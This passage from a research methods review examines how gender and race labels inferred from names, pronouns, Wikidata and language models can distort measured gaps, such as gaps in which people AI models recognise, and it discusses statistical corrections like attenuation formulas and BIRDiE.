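| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| gender (uses US Social Security records) | 3.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 81.0% |

Much of the two language models' lead in accuracy over Genderize.io came from labelling far fewer names, which were easier, as the higher ceilings show. On the 735 names that both Claude Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each agreed with the majority 85.4% of the time, so Haiku's lead of almost 15 points disappeared. On the 2,308 names that both Gemini and Genderize.io labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority 87.7% of the time and Genderize.io 80.9%. Gemini's lead shrank from 17 points to 7, so about 60% of it came from which names it labelled.

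Gemini labelled about a quarter of the names that Genderize.io left unlabelled, and 87.7% of those labels matched the majority. Haiku labelled only 4% of the same names.

Researchers choose the threshold for labelling a name when they use a frequency table, but with a language model the threshold depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In a trial on 200 Chinese names, Haiku labelled 8% when the prompt asked for a person's likely gender and offered "Unknown" as an answer. When the researchers asked which gender the name was more commonly associated with, Haiku labelled all of them, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 55%. Two studies that use the same model and names but different prompts could therefore end up with very different samples.

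These scores count every name once, however many people have it, and rare names are usually harder to label. A few common names can cover most of a population. Gautam and colleagues cite a century of Israeli records in which 3% of the names accounted for 91% of the people. In *Who Gets Counted?*, weighting the Chinese names by how many people have them raised majority agreement to 84.2% for Genderize.io, 91.6% for Haiku and 97.6% for Gemini.

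The tools did much better on 300 authors cited in political science journals, most of whom had Western names. Every tool was right for at least 97% of the authors it labelled, and Haiku labelled 96% of the sample. An assistant judged the authors' gender from public profiles for comparison, so "right" here means agreement with perceived gender.

Some older models were less likely to treat a name as ambiguous. You et al. asked five models to classify names from American, Canadian and French birth records as male, female or neutral. On the American names, GPT-3.5 was right for 92% of male names and 97% of female names but only 16% of neutral ones. Llama 2 labelled almost every name neutral, so it was right for nearly all the neutral names but only 2% of the male ones.

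Some names also change gender over time. In the American records, Victory was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. Adding a birth year to the prompt lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on neutral names from 30% to 7%, even though the year should have helped.

### The case against using names

Gautam and colleagues object that nobody can know the error rate without asking people, and their objection applies even when a researcher cites a good validation study. They argue that one can learn little about users in India or American authors of another century from Lockhart and colleagues' survey, whose respondents were mostly social scientists in the United States. Lockhart and colleagues agree that overall error rates will vary between populations, but they expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable.

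The marathon study gives this expectation some support. Genderize.io would have an error rate of 28% on an equal mix of the Chinese women and men in the survey, close to the 26% for Chinese runners. This comparison covers only one group and one tool, and it doesn't help with groups that no one has surveyed.

A second objection is that names are better suited to studying how others perceive a person's gender than to studying the person's gender identity. Gautam and colleagues criticise Mohammad's 2020 analysis of computational linguistics papers for using names to study both who writes the papers, which concerns identity, and who gets cited, which concerns perception.

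Even a study of perceived gender has to consider who is reading the name. An Italian reader would take Tolvani for a man, and a reader who sees Wei Zhang's name in Chinese characters has a clue to gender that the English spelling lacks.

The third objection is that a system with two labels erases non-binary people. Adding a "neutral" category does not solve this, because that label describes the name, not the person. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one. A tool would presumably label many of the others male or female. Gautam and colleagues conclude that an inclusive analysis requires researchers to stop using names as a stand-in for gender.

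### When name-based labels can still be useful

The main defence of using names is practical. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) accepts that asking people is the most valid way to learn their identity, but argues that nobody could do this for a dataset as large as the one it uses. Employers' records are often unavailable to outsiders and hard to match with publications. Names are already in the data, and the paper uses them only to describe whole research communities.

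This defence works best for estimating the share of women in a large group, because some errors cancel out. If p is the true share of women, a is the share of women whom the tool labels male, and b is the share of men whom it labels female, then:

estimated share = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

About 41% of the women and men in Lockhart and colleagues' survey were women. With a at 6.6% and b at 1.9%, the estimate would be about 39%, which is close enough for many purposes. For a group of Chinese scholars who are half women, a is 43% and b is 13%, and the estimate falls to 35%. A researcher who knows these error rates can work backwards:

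true share = (estimated share − b) / (1 − a − b) = (0.35 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.43 − 0.13) = 0.50

The correction requires self-reports from a sample of the same population. Even then it covers only women and men who received a label.

The difference between two shares can be more reliable than either share alone. Wagner and colleagues found that women made up 38.2% of researchers credited in case studies and 33.6% of research paper authors. Because they labelled both groups with the same procedure, similar errors would affect both figures and largely cancel in the difference. The errors would not cancel this way if one group contained many more people with romanised Chinese names.

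A study of what models know needs more accurate labels because it links each person's label to whether the model recognised that person, and wrong labels can distort the measured gender gap. Lockhart and colleagues warn against using name-based labels as a variable in a regression, because the errors correlate with other characteristics such as ethnicity. They recommend labelling individuals only in groups for which the tools are accurate, or not using the method at all if the question concerns identity.

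### Labels in the studies of model knowledge

Some studies of what models know don't need to guess gender from names. Rhue and colleagues asked about Oscars whose names give the winner's gender, and Wang and Song took gender labels from Wikidata.

Liu and colleagues do not say where the gender labels for their 100,000 physicists came from. They write in their ethics statement that they "do not infer attributes from names or images", but they do not specify in the appendix who recorded the genders that the models' profiles had to match. OpenAlex, the source of the sample, does not normally list an author's gender. Wikipedia, which they used for comparison, covers only about 1.3% of the men and 0.6% of the women, so it cannot have supplied most of the labels.

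They may have used labels that someone else had assigned, perhaps from names, which would be consistent with the ethics statement. If so, their adjusted gender gap comes from the kind of regression that Lockhart and colleagues warn against. They also give no error rate for the labels and do not say whether they left out physicists whose gender was unclear, so readers cannot tell how many people with names like Andrea Tolvani or Wei Zhang are in the wrong group.

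## Gender labels taken from occupations, pronouns and public records

American name records give Andrea Tolvani the wrong gender label, but other sources might give the right one. His university page may use "he" for him, and a Wikidata editor may have entered "male". Researchers also take labels from the prizes people win and the jobs they do. Some of these sources record something about Tolvani himself, while others record only something about a group he belongs to.

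### Occupations and prize categories

Some gender labels come from the category in which a person competed, such as Best Actress or a women's marathon. A non-binary performer who has to choose between Best Actor and Best Actress is therefore still labeled male or female.

Most categories don't indicate gender. Rhue and colleagues took the genders of Oscar and Nobel winners from historical records, but they had no such records for start-up founders, so they predicted founders' genders from first names. Errors in those predictions affect their recall figures for male and female founders but not for prize winners. They also used first names to label the gender of the people the models named, so the same kind of error can affect their counts of women among the wrong answers for all three lists.

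Researchers can't reliably infer a missing gender label from a person's occupation, even when one gender dominates it. Kronk (2026) found in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* that women make up 81.4% of the nurses in Wikidata and 11.2% of the physicists. A researcher who labelled every physicist a man would be right about 89% of the time but would mislabel all the women, including Marie Curie.

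These errors can do more damage than their number suggests. Suppose an occupation has 900 women and 100 men, and the men are unusually prominent, perhaps because they hold many of the senior posts:

| | Women | Men | Everyone, labelled "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recognised by the model | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Share recognised | 10% | 40% | 13% |

Labelling every nurse a woman is right for 90% of the nurses in this example. But 40 of the 130 nurses the model recognises are men, so 31% of the labels in that group are wrong. The real gap of 30 percentage points between the recognition rates for men and women also disappears, because nobody is labelled a man. The researcher could add physicists and label them all men, but any difference between the two groups might come from how much people write about each field.

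### Occupation labels in bias tests

Tests of stereotyping label occupations "male" or "female", which can make sense because the tests examine what a model associates with a job. The labels may come from labour statistics, such as the share of women among American secretaries, or from associations between words.

Rhue and colleagues measured such associations with GloVe, an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it. They built a female vector from words such as "she" and "woman" and a male vector from words such as "he" and "man". They then compared both with the words for each founder's industry and company, using cosine similarity:

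cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the vectors a and b point in nearly the same direction, and close to 0 when they are nearly at right angles. The researchers used these scores to study whether the wording of a question leads a model to give women's names, not to decide any founder's gender.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) instead uses a language model's own predictions. It compares the probabilities of two pronouns in a sentence such as "he is a surgeon" or "she is a surgeon":

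association = log P("he") − log P("she")

A positive score means the model assigns "he" a higher probability. The score is the same for every surgeon, so it describes a stereotype of surgeons and contains no information about any one of them.

Gender stereotypes about occupations vary by country. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, researchers asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Americans strongly associated both secretaries and hairdressers with women. Indians associated secretaries with men and were close to neutral on hairdressers.

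Labour statistics and public perception of an occupation's gender can also disagree. In a survey of only 30 Americans, answers closely followed official employment figures, with a correlation of 0.95, but in India the correlation was 0.42. Most of the disagreement there concerned informal work, where official surveys tend to undercount women. An Indian occupation could therefore get one label from the statistics and another from public perception.

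A model's gender associations also depend on how researchers ask about them. When asked directly who performs a role, the models in the study mostly agreed with the local survey. When asked for a film, podcast or other media about someone in the same role, they produced more men. Across five general-purpose models, the average male share rose from 44% to 66%, and for cooks it rose from 16% to 79%. The 44% and 16% figures are approximate because the researchers converted them from a five-point scale. The shift was larger in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili than in English, and absent in Hausa. Someone using these models to label the occupation "cook" could therefore get "female" from one prompt and "male" from another.

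### Pronouns in biographies

A pronoun usually comes from someone writing about a particular person. If Tolvani wrote his own university page, "he" is close to a self-report and corrects the wrong label his first name would have produced. But an American journalist who knew only his name might write "she", repeating the mistake.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied software that predicts people's occupations from their online biographies. Nobody had asked these people their gender, so the study used the pronouns "he" and "she" in the biographies as a substitute. For each occupation, it compared the two groups' true positive rates, such as the share of actual surgeons in each group whom the software classified as surgeons. Later researchers have reused the biographies, and *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* describes a collection of more than 400,000,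 covering 28 occupations.

Pronouns suit this comparison because the label comes from the same text that the software processes. But De-Arteaga and colleagues still found some bias after deleting first names and pronouns, because other words in a biography also correlate with gender.

A program that assigns gender by counting "he" and "she" has no label for someone whose biography uses "they", and it may count pronouns that refer to someone else. If a biography calls a chemist "they" throughout but uses "he" twice for the chemist's husband, the program labels the chemist a man. Counting "they" as well doesn't fully solve the problem, because the word may refer to the chemist's research group.

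A different error occurs when a person changes pronouns. If a physicist began using "she" in 2022, twenty years of earlier articles may still use "he", and the old pronoun will be more common in a simple count. Using only recent text would help, but many people have little recent text written about them.

Some languages do not mark gender in pronouns. Finnish uses *hän* for everyone, and Turkish uses *o*. A researcher who translates a Turkish biography into English before counting pronouns may record a gender that the translation program guessed. In other languages, nouns can indicate gender. The word *professor* instead of *professora* on a Portuguese page can identify Tolvani as a man, even if the page contains no pronoun.

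The Program for Cooperative Cataloging, a library network, warns in a report by its gender task group, PCC (2025), that titles and gendered nouns do not always match a person's gender identity. One way to handle this is to publish the rules for assigning labels, so that readers can judge the evidence for themselves. For example, Beyond Notability, a history project, labels someone a woman if a source calls her "Mrs" or "Miss", or if she attended a girls' school.

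Pronouns also require that someone has written at least a few sentences about the person. A study that relies on them therefore leaves out researchers with no online biography, who are probably the people models know least about.

### Gender entries in Wikidata

Wikidata has a "sex or gender" field, so researchers don't need to read biographies to find a label. On 6 August 2026 Kronk downloaded records for 6,505,428 people and found this field filled in for 80.28% of them. Of the people with an entry, 71.27% were listed as male, 28.71% as female and 0.02% as non-binary or trans. Women would make up between 23% of the whole download, if everyone without an entry were a man, and 43%, if everyone without one were a woman.

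Kronk used Little's test to check whether the entries were missing purely by chance, and the test rejected that possibility. Further analysis suggested that other recorded facts about a person could explain which entries were missing. The factors Kronk tried included the number of Wikipedia articles about the person, citizenship and birth after 1900. Statisticians call this pattern "missing at random", even though the gaps depend on other recorded facts. Kronk notes that the analysis cannot prove this explanation, because whether a person's gender is missing might also depend on the gender itself.

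In a dataset this large, Little's test would detect even a tiny pattern in the missing entries, and the paper does not report how strongly each factor matters. So the people without an entry differ from the others, but the audit does not show which groups are missing the most labels.

The download also seems to be incomplete. Metilli and Paolini's *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata* counted about 7.5 million people with a gender entry in April 2022, while the 2026 audit found only 5.2 million. Earlier coverage figures were higher too, at 89.4% in *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) and 93.8% in an announcement that Metilli and Paolini date to June 2015. The apparent fall to 80% may be due more to which records the download included than to any change in Wikidata.

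Coverage can be much worse in datasets made from parts of Wikidata. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, tested how well models predict people's occupations, using three million facts from Wikidata. Only 1,020 of their 3,763 test cases had a gender entry, 871 for men and 149 for women. The labelled cases included one female footballer and no female screenwriters, so the researchers could conclude almost nothing about women in those jobs. They left out other genders because they had too little data.

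Nationality is harder still to take from Wikidata. Only 38.26% of the people in Kronk's download had a citizenship entry.

#### Who enters the labels, and on what evidence

Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, added many of Wikidata's gender entries. In February 2013 a user asked for permission to run one, arguing that everyone in Wikipedia's category "Women physicists" must be female. Metilli and Paolini identified at least seven bots that added genders during Wikidata's first two years. Some copied from Wikipedia categories or library databases. Others relied on first names, labeling everyone called Alice as a woman, or counted the pronouns in a person's Wikipedia article. Volunteers have corrected some of the resulting errors, but Metilli and Paolini think many probably remain.

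A researcher who uses Wikidata to avoid guessing gender from first names may therefore still get labels that were guessed that way. If a bot labelled Tolvani from an American name list, his entry lists him as female, and a downloaded table of genders doesn't show whether that label came from a name list or an interview.

Volunteers also add gender labels, sometimes in a hurry. In the Wikidata Game, they click through entries and assign a gender to each. In *Add a way to flag items for attention*, a player complains that the game sometimes shows a band listed as a person. Clicking "I'm not sure" only passes the band on to another player, who may give it a gender by mistake. According to notes on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track their work, a gender entry requires no reference, and some entries for personal pronouns come from the gender field. Checking one field against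 the other may therefore mean comparing an entry with its own copy.

Even a correct entry can be ambiguous. Since 2013, a single Wikidata field has covered both sex and gender, so "male" may refer to a birth certificate or to an identity. After Chelsea Manning, the American whistleblower, announced in August 2013 that she was a trans woman, editors repeatedly reversed one another's changes to her entry. From 2014 to 2016, Wikidata's categories did not count trans women as women, so a search for all women left them out. Researchers can still exclude them by accident, because Wikidata gives trans women a separate value from "female".

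By November 2024 Wikidata had marked its gender field as potentially violating privacy and advised editors to fill it in only when a person's gender is widely known or the person has openly stated it. PCC points out that contributors may not follow this advice and that many bulk edits receive no individual review. In 2022 PCC approved a recommendation that libraries stop recording gender, and by August 2025 they had deleted the field from all existing name records in PCC's shared file. Wikidata could still contain gender labels that bots had already copied from library data.

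These problems probably matter less for celebrities, whose entries many people read and correct, than for scientists. In *DIVINWD*, Saletti, Consonni and colleagues used Wikidata to study people who write scholarly articles. Where a person had no gender entry, they used Genderize.io, which guesses gender from first names. These guesses reduced the share of people without a label to less than 1%. Saletti and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many labels are guesses and check whether their results change without those labels.

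Guessed gender labels in Wikidata can also end up in tables of names. In *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry*, Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière (2025) built a table of 65,263 first names from the gender entries of 7.8 million people in Wikidata to study how often researchers cite authors with masculine or feminine names. They object to treating a name's gender as its bearer's. Using the table to label individuals would repeat the bots' mistakes. If a bot had labelled 1,000 people called Andrea as women when 300 of them were men, the table would show Andrea as 100% female, and checking it against Wikidata would reveal no errors.

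### When a model labels the people it is tested on

A language model can label people's gender in seconds, but using those labels to test what the same model knows about those people is circular. The model can recall the gender of people it knows, but it has to guess for the others from their name or occupation, so its labelling errors fall mostly on people it doesn't know.

Suppose a model knows 40 of 100 female physicists and 40 of 100 male physicists, so there is no gender gap. It labels the gender of all 80 correctly. It also correctly labels the 60 men it doesn't know, but it labels 18 of the 60 women it doesn't know as men, perhaps because most physicists are men.

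| | Labelled female | Labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | 40 | 40 |
| Unknown to the model | 42 | 78 |
| Share known | 49% | 34% |

The researcher would report that the model's knowledge of women is better by 15 percentage points, although its knowledge of both groups is equally good. Letting the model answer "unknown" could distort the results further. If it labelled only the people it had information about, it would appear to have information about everyone in both groups.

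Using a second model to assign the labels reduces the problem but may not remove it. Two models trained on similar text will probably have information about many of the same people and produce similar guesses for the rest.

A model is a safer labeller when it is given the evidence. In the study of 22 roles, GPT-4o-mini identified the gender of the main characters in the generated media. When two human annotators had chosen the same specific gender, the model agreed with them 97% of the time. Researchers could give a model Tolvani's university page and ask which pronoun the page uses for him. They should also let it answer that the page uses none, since Wang and Song's experiments with celebrity names showed that models sometimes fill gaps in a text from memory.

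## How wrong and missing labels change the measured gap

Suppose a model recognises 50% of the men in a study and 42% of the women, so the true gap is eight percentage points. The researcher doesn't know anyone's gender and relies on labels. Of the people labelled "man", 95% are men, and of those labelled "woman", 80% are women. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

recognition among people labelled "man" = 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.496

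recognition among people labelled "woman" = 0.80 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.436

The measured gap is 0.06 instead of 0.08, because each group contains some members of the other and the two averages move closer together.

### When errors only shrink the gap

Let m and w be the model's recognition rates for men and women, and let a and b be the shares of "man" and "woman" labels that are right. Then:

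measured gap = [a × m + (1 − a) × w] − [b × w + (1 − b) × m] = (a + b − 1) × (m − w)

The true gap is m − w, and the measured gap here is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.75, times that. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (Aigner, 1973) derived it for variables with two values.

The formula uses the share of labels that are correct, which depends on the mix of women and men as well as on the tool. In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, Genderize.io mislabelled about 6.6% of women and 1.9% of men. At those rates, the multiplier is 0.92 in a field that is half women. In a field that is 5% women, mislabelled men make up 28% of the people labelled "woman", and the multiplier falls to 0.72.

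Published checks suggest that wrong labels shrink the measured gap modestly in many samples. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) compared two labelling methods on the same 2,351 authors. One was wrong for 2.4% of the authors it labelled male and 4.2% of those it labelled female, which gives a multiplier of 0.93. The other was wrong for 1.8% and 12.3%, which gives 0.86. An eight-point gap would appear as 7.5 points with the first method and 6.9 with the second. Under this formula, the gap can't change direction unless a method's two error rates add up to more than 100%.

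But the derivation assumes that the model recognises mislabelled men exactly as often as correctly labelled men, and likewise for women. Statisticians call labelling errors that meet this assumption nondifferential. *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) explains that the effect on the result is much harder to predict when the assumption fails.

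Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured the effect of such errors on a pay gap. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It missed 55% of the remote jobs, often because a long posting mentioned remote work only once. Jobs with long postings tend to pay more. Among the kinds of job where remote work was rarest, remote jobs paid 0.42 more on a logarithmic scale. Attenuation alone would have reduced this gap to 0.25, but the measured gap was 0.14. Correcting for attenuation by dividing 0.14 by the multiplier of about 0.6 gives 0.23, little more than half the true gap. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected the error.

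### When name origin affects both the label and recognition

Gender labels can have the same problem. Tools that infer gender from names make far more errors on romanised Chinese names than on Western ones, and in Li's benchmark, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names. So the people whose gender is hardest to label may also be the people models recognise least often.

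The following example has four groups of 200 people:

| Group | Recognised by the model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men with Western names | 120 | 0.60 |
| Women with Western names | 104 | 0.52 |
| Men with East Asian names | 60 | 0.30 |
| Women with East Asian names | 60 | 0.30 |

The model recognises 180 of the 400 men (0.45) and 164 of the 400 women (0.41), so the true gap is 0.04. Now suppose that every Western name gets the right label. The measured gap depends on what the researcher does with the East Asian names:

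| Treatment of the East Asian names | Rate for "man" | Rate for "woman" | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled correctly | 180/400 = 0.45 | 164/400 = 0.41 | 0.04 |
| All left unlabelled | 120/200 = 0.60 | 104/200 = 0.52 | 0.08 |
| All labelled "man" | 240/600 = 0.40 | 104/200 = 0.52 | −0.12 |
| All labelled "woman" | 120/200 = 0.60 | 224/600 = 0.37 | 0.23 |

Leaving out the East Asian names doubles the measured gap, even though every remaining label is correct. The resulting gap of 0.08 is accurate for people with Western names, but it would be wrong to report it for the whole sample.

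Labelling all the East Asian names "man" reverses the measured gap, to −0.12. The model appears to know more about women because 400 people it rarely recognises are all counted as men. Two-thirds of the "man" labels and all the "woman" labels are right, so the attenuation formula predicts a measured gap of 0.67 × 0.04, or about 0.03. Dividing −0.12 by 0.67 to correct it would give −0.18, which is even further from the true gap of 0.04.

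Adding name origin to a regression doesn't recover 0.04 either. Nobody with an East Asian name is labeled "woman", so the regression can compare men and women only among Western names, and it returns 0.08.

Gautam and colleagues warn against both common ways of handling uninformative names. Giving everyone with such a name the more common gender causes systematic error, and excluding them causes selection bias. Researchers who exclude names often check whether the share of women stays the same under stricter rules. *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?* (2026), a study of citation, labelled about 75% of 465,707 scientists using a 90% threshold. Raising the threshold to 99% reduced coverage to 62% but changed the share of women only from 20.7% to 20.9%. A stable share of women doesn't show that a gap in some other outcome is stable too. In the four-group example, removing the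 East Asian names doubles the gap, even though women make up exactly half of the sample either way.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap without reversing it. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and rejects everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged racial group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. An analyst who assumes everyone belongs to their neighbourhood's majority group finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40.

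### A test on voters whose race is known

Measuring these distortions requires a dataset with the true labels. For race, *Who Gets Counted?* used North Carolina's voter records, which include each voter's party, year of birth and self-reported race. The researchers had several tools label the race of 19,998 voters from their names, and in some cases their addresses, then used those labels to estimate two differences between Black and White voters.

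| Source of the race labels | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| pyethnicity, a program trained on voter records | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model | 18.5 points | 4.8 years |
| Haiku, with pyethnicity filling in missing labels | 26.7 points | 4.2 years |

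Of the Black voters, 73.3% were registered Democrats, compared with 20.4% of the White voters. All the tools' hard labels, which place each person entirely in one group, understated this gap by 36% to 65%, mainly because the labelled groups mixed people of different races. One tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of the Black voters as White, so its "White" group included thousands of Black voters, most of them registered Democrats.

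The age gap went wrong for a different reason. Haiku labelled only about half of the voters and was right for 89% of those it labelled, the highest conditional accuracy of any tool. It also produced the largest error in the age gap, overstating it by 6.0 years. To find out why, the researchers split the error into two parts:

total error = (gap using the tool's labels − gap using true race, labelled voters only) + (gap using true race, labelled voters only − true gap)

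The first part comes from wrong labels and the second from missing ones. For Haiku, missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so those it did label were younger than Black voters overall. The researchers suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, though they could not test this.

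Filling in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's almost eliminated the error in the age gap. But it made the registration gap less accurate, because some of pyethnicity's labels were wrong. The best way to handle missing labels can therefore differ between two outcomes measured on the same people.

These figures cover two outcomes in one state, so they show that large distortions can happen, but not how large distortions usually are. The tools' task was also harder than inferring gender from Western names usually is, because surnames are a weak guide to whether an American is Black or White.

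### How BIRDiE recovers the gap

The same researchers came much closer to the true registration gap with BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) presents this method for data that doesn't record people's race. BIRDiE starts with the probability that each person belongs to each racial group, calculated from census data on surnames and places of residence. It then estimates the outcome rates for each group that best explain the outcomes observed across many surnames.

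Two invented surnames with equally many bearers show the idea. Of the people with the first surname, 90% are Black, 10% are White and 68% are Democrats. Of those with the second, 20% are Black, 80% are White and 31% are Democrats. If B and W are the shares of Democrats among Black and White people, then:

0.9 × B + 0.1 × W = 0.68

0.2 × B + 0.8 × W = 0.31

The solution is about 73% for B and 20% for W, a gap of 53 points. Hard labels, which count everyone with the first surname as Black and everyone with the second as White, would give a gap of only 37 points. Weighting each person by the probabilities, so that someone with the first surname counts as 0.9 of a Black person and 0.1 of a White person, gives an even smaller gap of 26 points. This method assumes that Black and White people with the same surname are equally likely to be Democrats.

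The estimates fall in the same order on real data. In a sample of a million North Carolina voters with a true gap of 54.6 points, McCartan and colleagues estimated a gap of 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with hard labels and 48.5 with BIRDiE. In *Who Gets Counted?*, the main BIRDiE estimates were within three points of the true values for registration and within 1.3 years for age. Both tests used North Carolina voters, so they are not independent evidence that the method works elsewhere.

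BIRDiE assumes that surnames don't predict the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. For example, White voters called Smith and White voters called Thomas in the same place must be equally likely to register as Democrats. The assumption fails if someone discriminates by name, or if a racial category combines groups with different surnames and different outcomes, as "Asian" does. McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by ancestry and found small departures from the assumption, but adding these groups to the analysis barely changed the results.

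How a method uses location also affects the measured gap. When *Who Gets Counted?* estimated a separate party pattern for each county using only surname-based probabilities, BIRDiE understated the gap by up to 12 points. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) discusses leaving location out of the race probabilities when it is known to break the assumptions, although this makes the estimate less precise.

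### Why BIRDiE does not transfer directly to gender

The assumption about names is much less plausible in a study of what models know. A person's name is unlikely to affect which party they join, but it is part of the question a model receives. Li and Shi list the uniqueness of a name among the factors that help explain whether models recognise a researcher.

In the four-group example, Western men's names belong to men, Western women's names belong to women, and East Asian names are split evenly between men and women. If names had no effect of their own, the model would recognise 56% of people with East Asian names, halfway between 60% and 52%, but it recognises 30%. Fitting the same kind of equations by least squares gives a gap of 0.08, twice the true one.

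A researcher could try to fix this by estimating the gap separately for each name origin, much as McCartan and colleagues did with ancestry groups. But that requires names within each origin that differ in how often they belong to women. If every East Asian name in the sample is equally likely to belong to a woman or a man, there is only one equation for two unknown rates, so it has no unique solution.

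Gender labels rely on first names, since surnames and addresses usually reveal little about gender. McCartan and colleagues caution that first names are riskier than surnames for their method, BIRDiE, because parents choose them, and that choice can reflect income and education. *Who Gets Counted?* concludes that no validated equivalent of BIRDiE exists for gender.

### Asking some of the people

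The most dependable remedy is to ask a sample of the people in the study for their gender. A researcher can then calculate the gap in that sample with the assigned labels and with the self-reports, subtract the first result from the second, and add the difference to the gap measured in the full study. If the assigned labels gave −0.12 in the sample and the self-reports gave 0.04, the correction would be +0.16. This works even when labeling errors are related to what the model knows, provided the sample represents the whole study.

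Farahat recommends sampling separately from each labelled group within each type of case, because a simple random sample may contain very few of the errors that matter. For a gender study, that means asking people labelled "man", people labelled "woman" and people without a label, within each name origin. Anyone who has to interpret the evidence should not see the model's results. In Farahat's data, a reader's judgments about remote work followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although the difference could have been due to chance.

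Self-reports can also help researchers choose better labelling rules. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used a name-based tool, with a stricter threshold for East Asian names, and had human coders judge perceived gender when the name was unclear. Among 811 computer science faculty who had reported their gender, the procedure mislabelled none of the women, two of the men and all 15 non-binary people. These results probably make the procedure look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers set the thresholds using the same survey.

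Cost and response rates limit this approach. Most of the scholars whom Lockhart and colleagues contacted did not take part, and if famous people reply less often, the sample will have its own selection problem. A small sample is also imprecise. With recognition rates like those in the four-group example, a gap estimated from the replies of 200 men and 200 women would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Combining the replies with the full set of labels reduces that margin only to the extent that the labels are informative.

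### Corrections and probabilities

Several studies correct their counts of women and men using known error rates. *Gender differences in research areas and topics* (2018) checked a random sample of 1,010 articles by hand, then multiplied its count of men by 1.138 and its count of women by 0.831. *A gender equality paradox in academic publishing* (2020) calculated separate correction factors for each country, which were high for China and Taiwan because of romanised names.

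These corrections improve estimates of how many women are in a field, but they can't correct a recognition gap. Multiplying by 0.831 scales both the number of women and the number of recognised women, so the recognition rate stays the same. Dividing the gap by the attenuation multiplier does change it, but the result is correct only if label errors are unrelated to recognition.

*Gender Representation on Journal Editorial Boards in the Mathematical Sciences* (2016) replaced hard labels with probabilities. The researchers checked 30 editorships that Genderize.io had labelled "woman" and agreed with 25 of the labels, so they counted each of the 783 unchecked editorships with that label as 0.833 of a woman and 0.167 of a man. This method also works well for estimating shares.

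Chen and colleagues proved that weighting by accurate probabilities gives the correct gap if gender is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name information. The four-group example meets this condition, and counting everyone with an East Asian name as half a man and half a woman gives the correct gap of 0.04. But suppose the model recognised 34% of the men with East Asian names and 26% of the women. The true gap would be 0.08, but the weighted estimate would still be 0.04, because weighting treats everyone with an ambiguous name alike. If models hold more information about men called Leslie than about women called Leslie, weighting will miss that difference too.

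### Reporting a range

Researchers can also acknowledge that the data don't determine a single figure for the gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that information such as names and addresses generally can't determine a gap between groups without strong assumptions, and showed how to calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data.

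In the four-group example, leaving the East Asian names unlabelled leaves 120 recognised and 280 unrecognised people without a gender label. Suppose the researcher knows from other records that half of these 400 people are men. If all 120 recognised people were men, the recognition rate would be 0.60 for men and 0.26 for women, a gap of 0.34. If all 120 were women, the rates would be 0.30 for men and 0.56 for women, a gap of −0.26. The researcher therefore can't tell from these data which gender the model recognises more often, even though the gap among labelled people is 0.08 in favour of men.

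The range is much narrower when few labels are missing. If only 20 people were unlabelled and the model recognised six of them, the gap would lie between 0.03 and 0.13 whatever their genders. The researcher could then conclude that the model recognises men more often, as long as the existing labels are right.

The researcher can also avoid overclaiming by giving results by name origin. They could report a gap of 0.08 for Western names, with full coverage, and no estimate for East Asian names, so readers would see whom the figure describes. This method needs enough people in each category and a reliable way to assign name origin. It also doesn't show what models know about the women and men whose names are hardest to label, unless the researcher collects self-reports from them.

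### Asking a question about names instead

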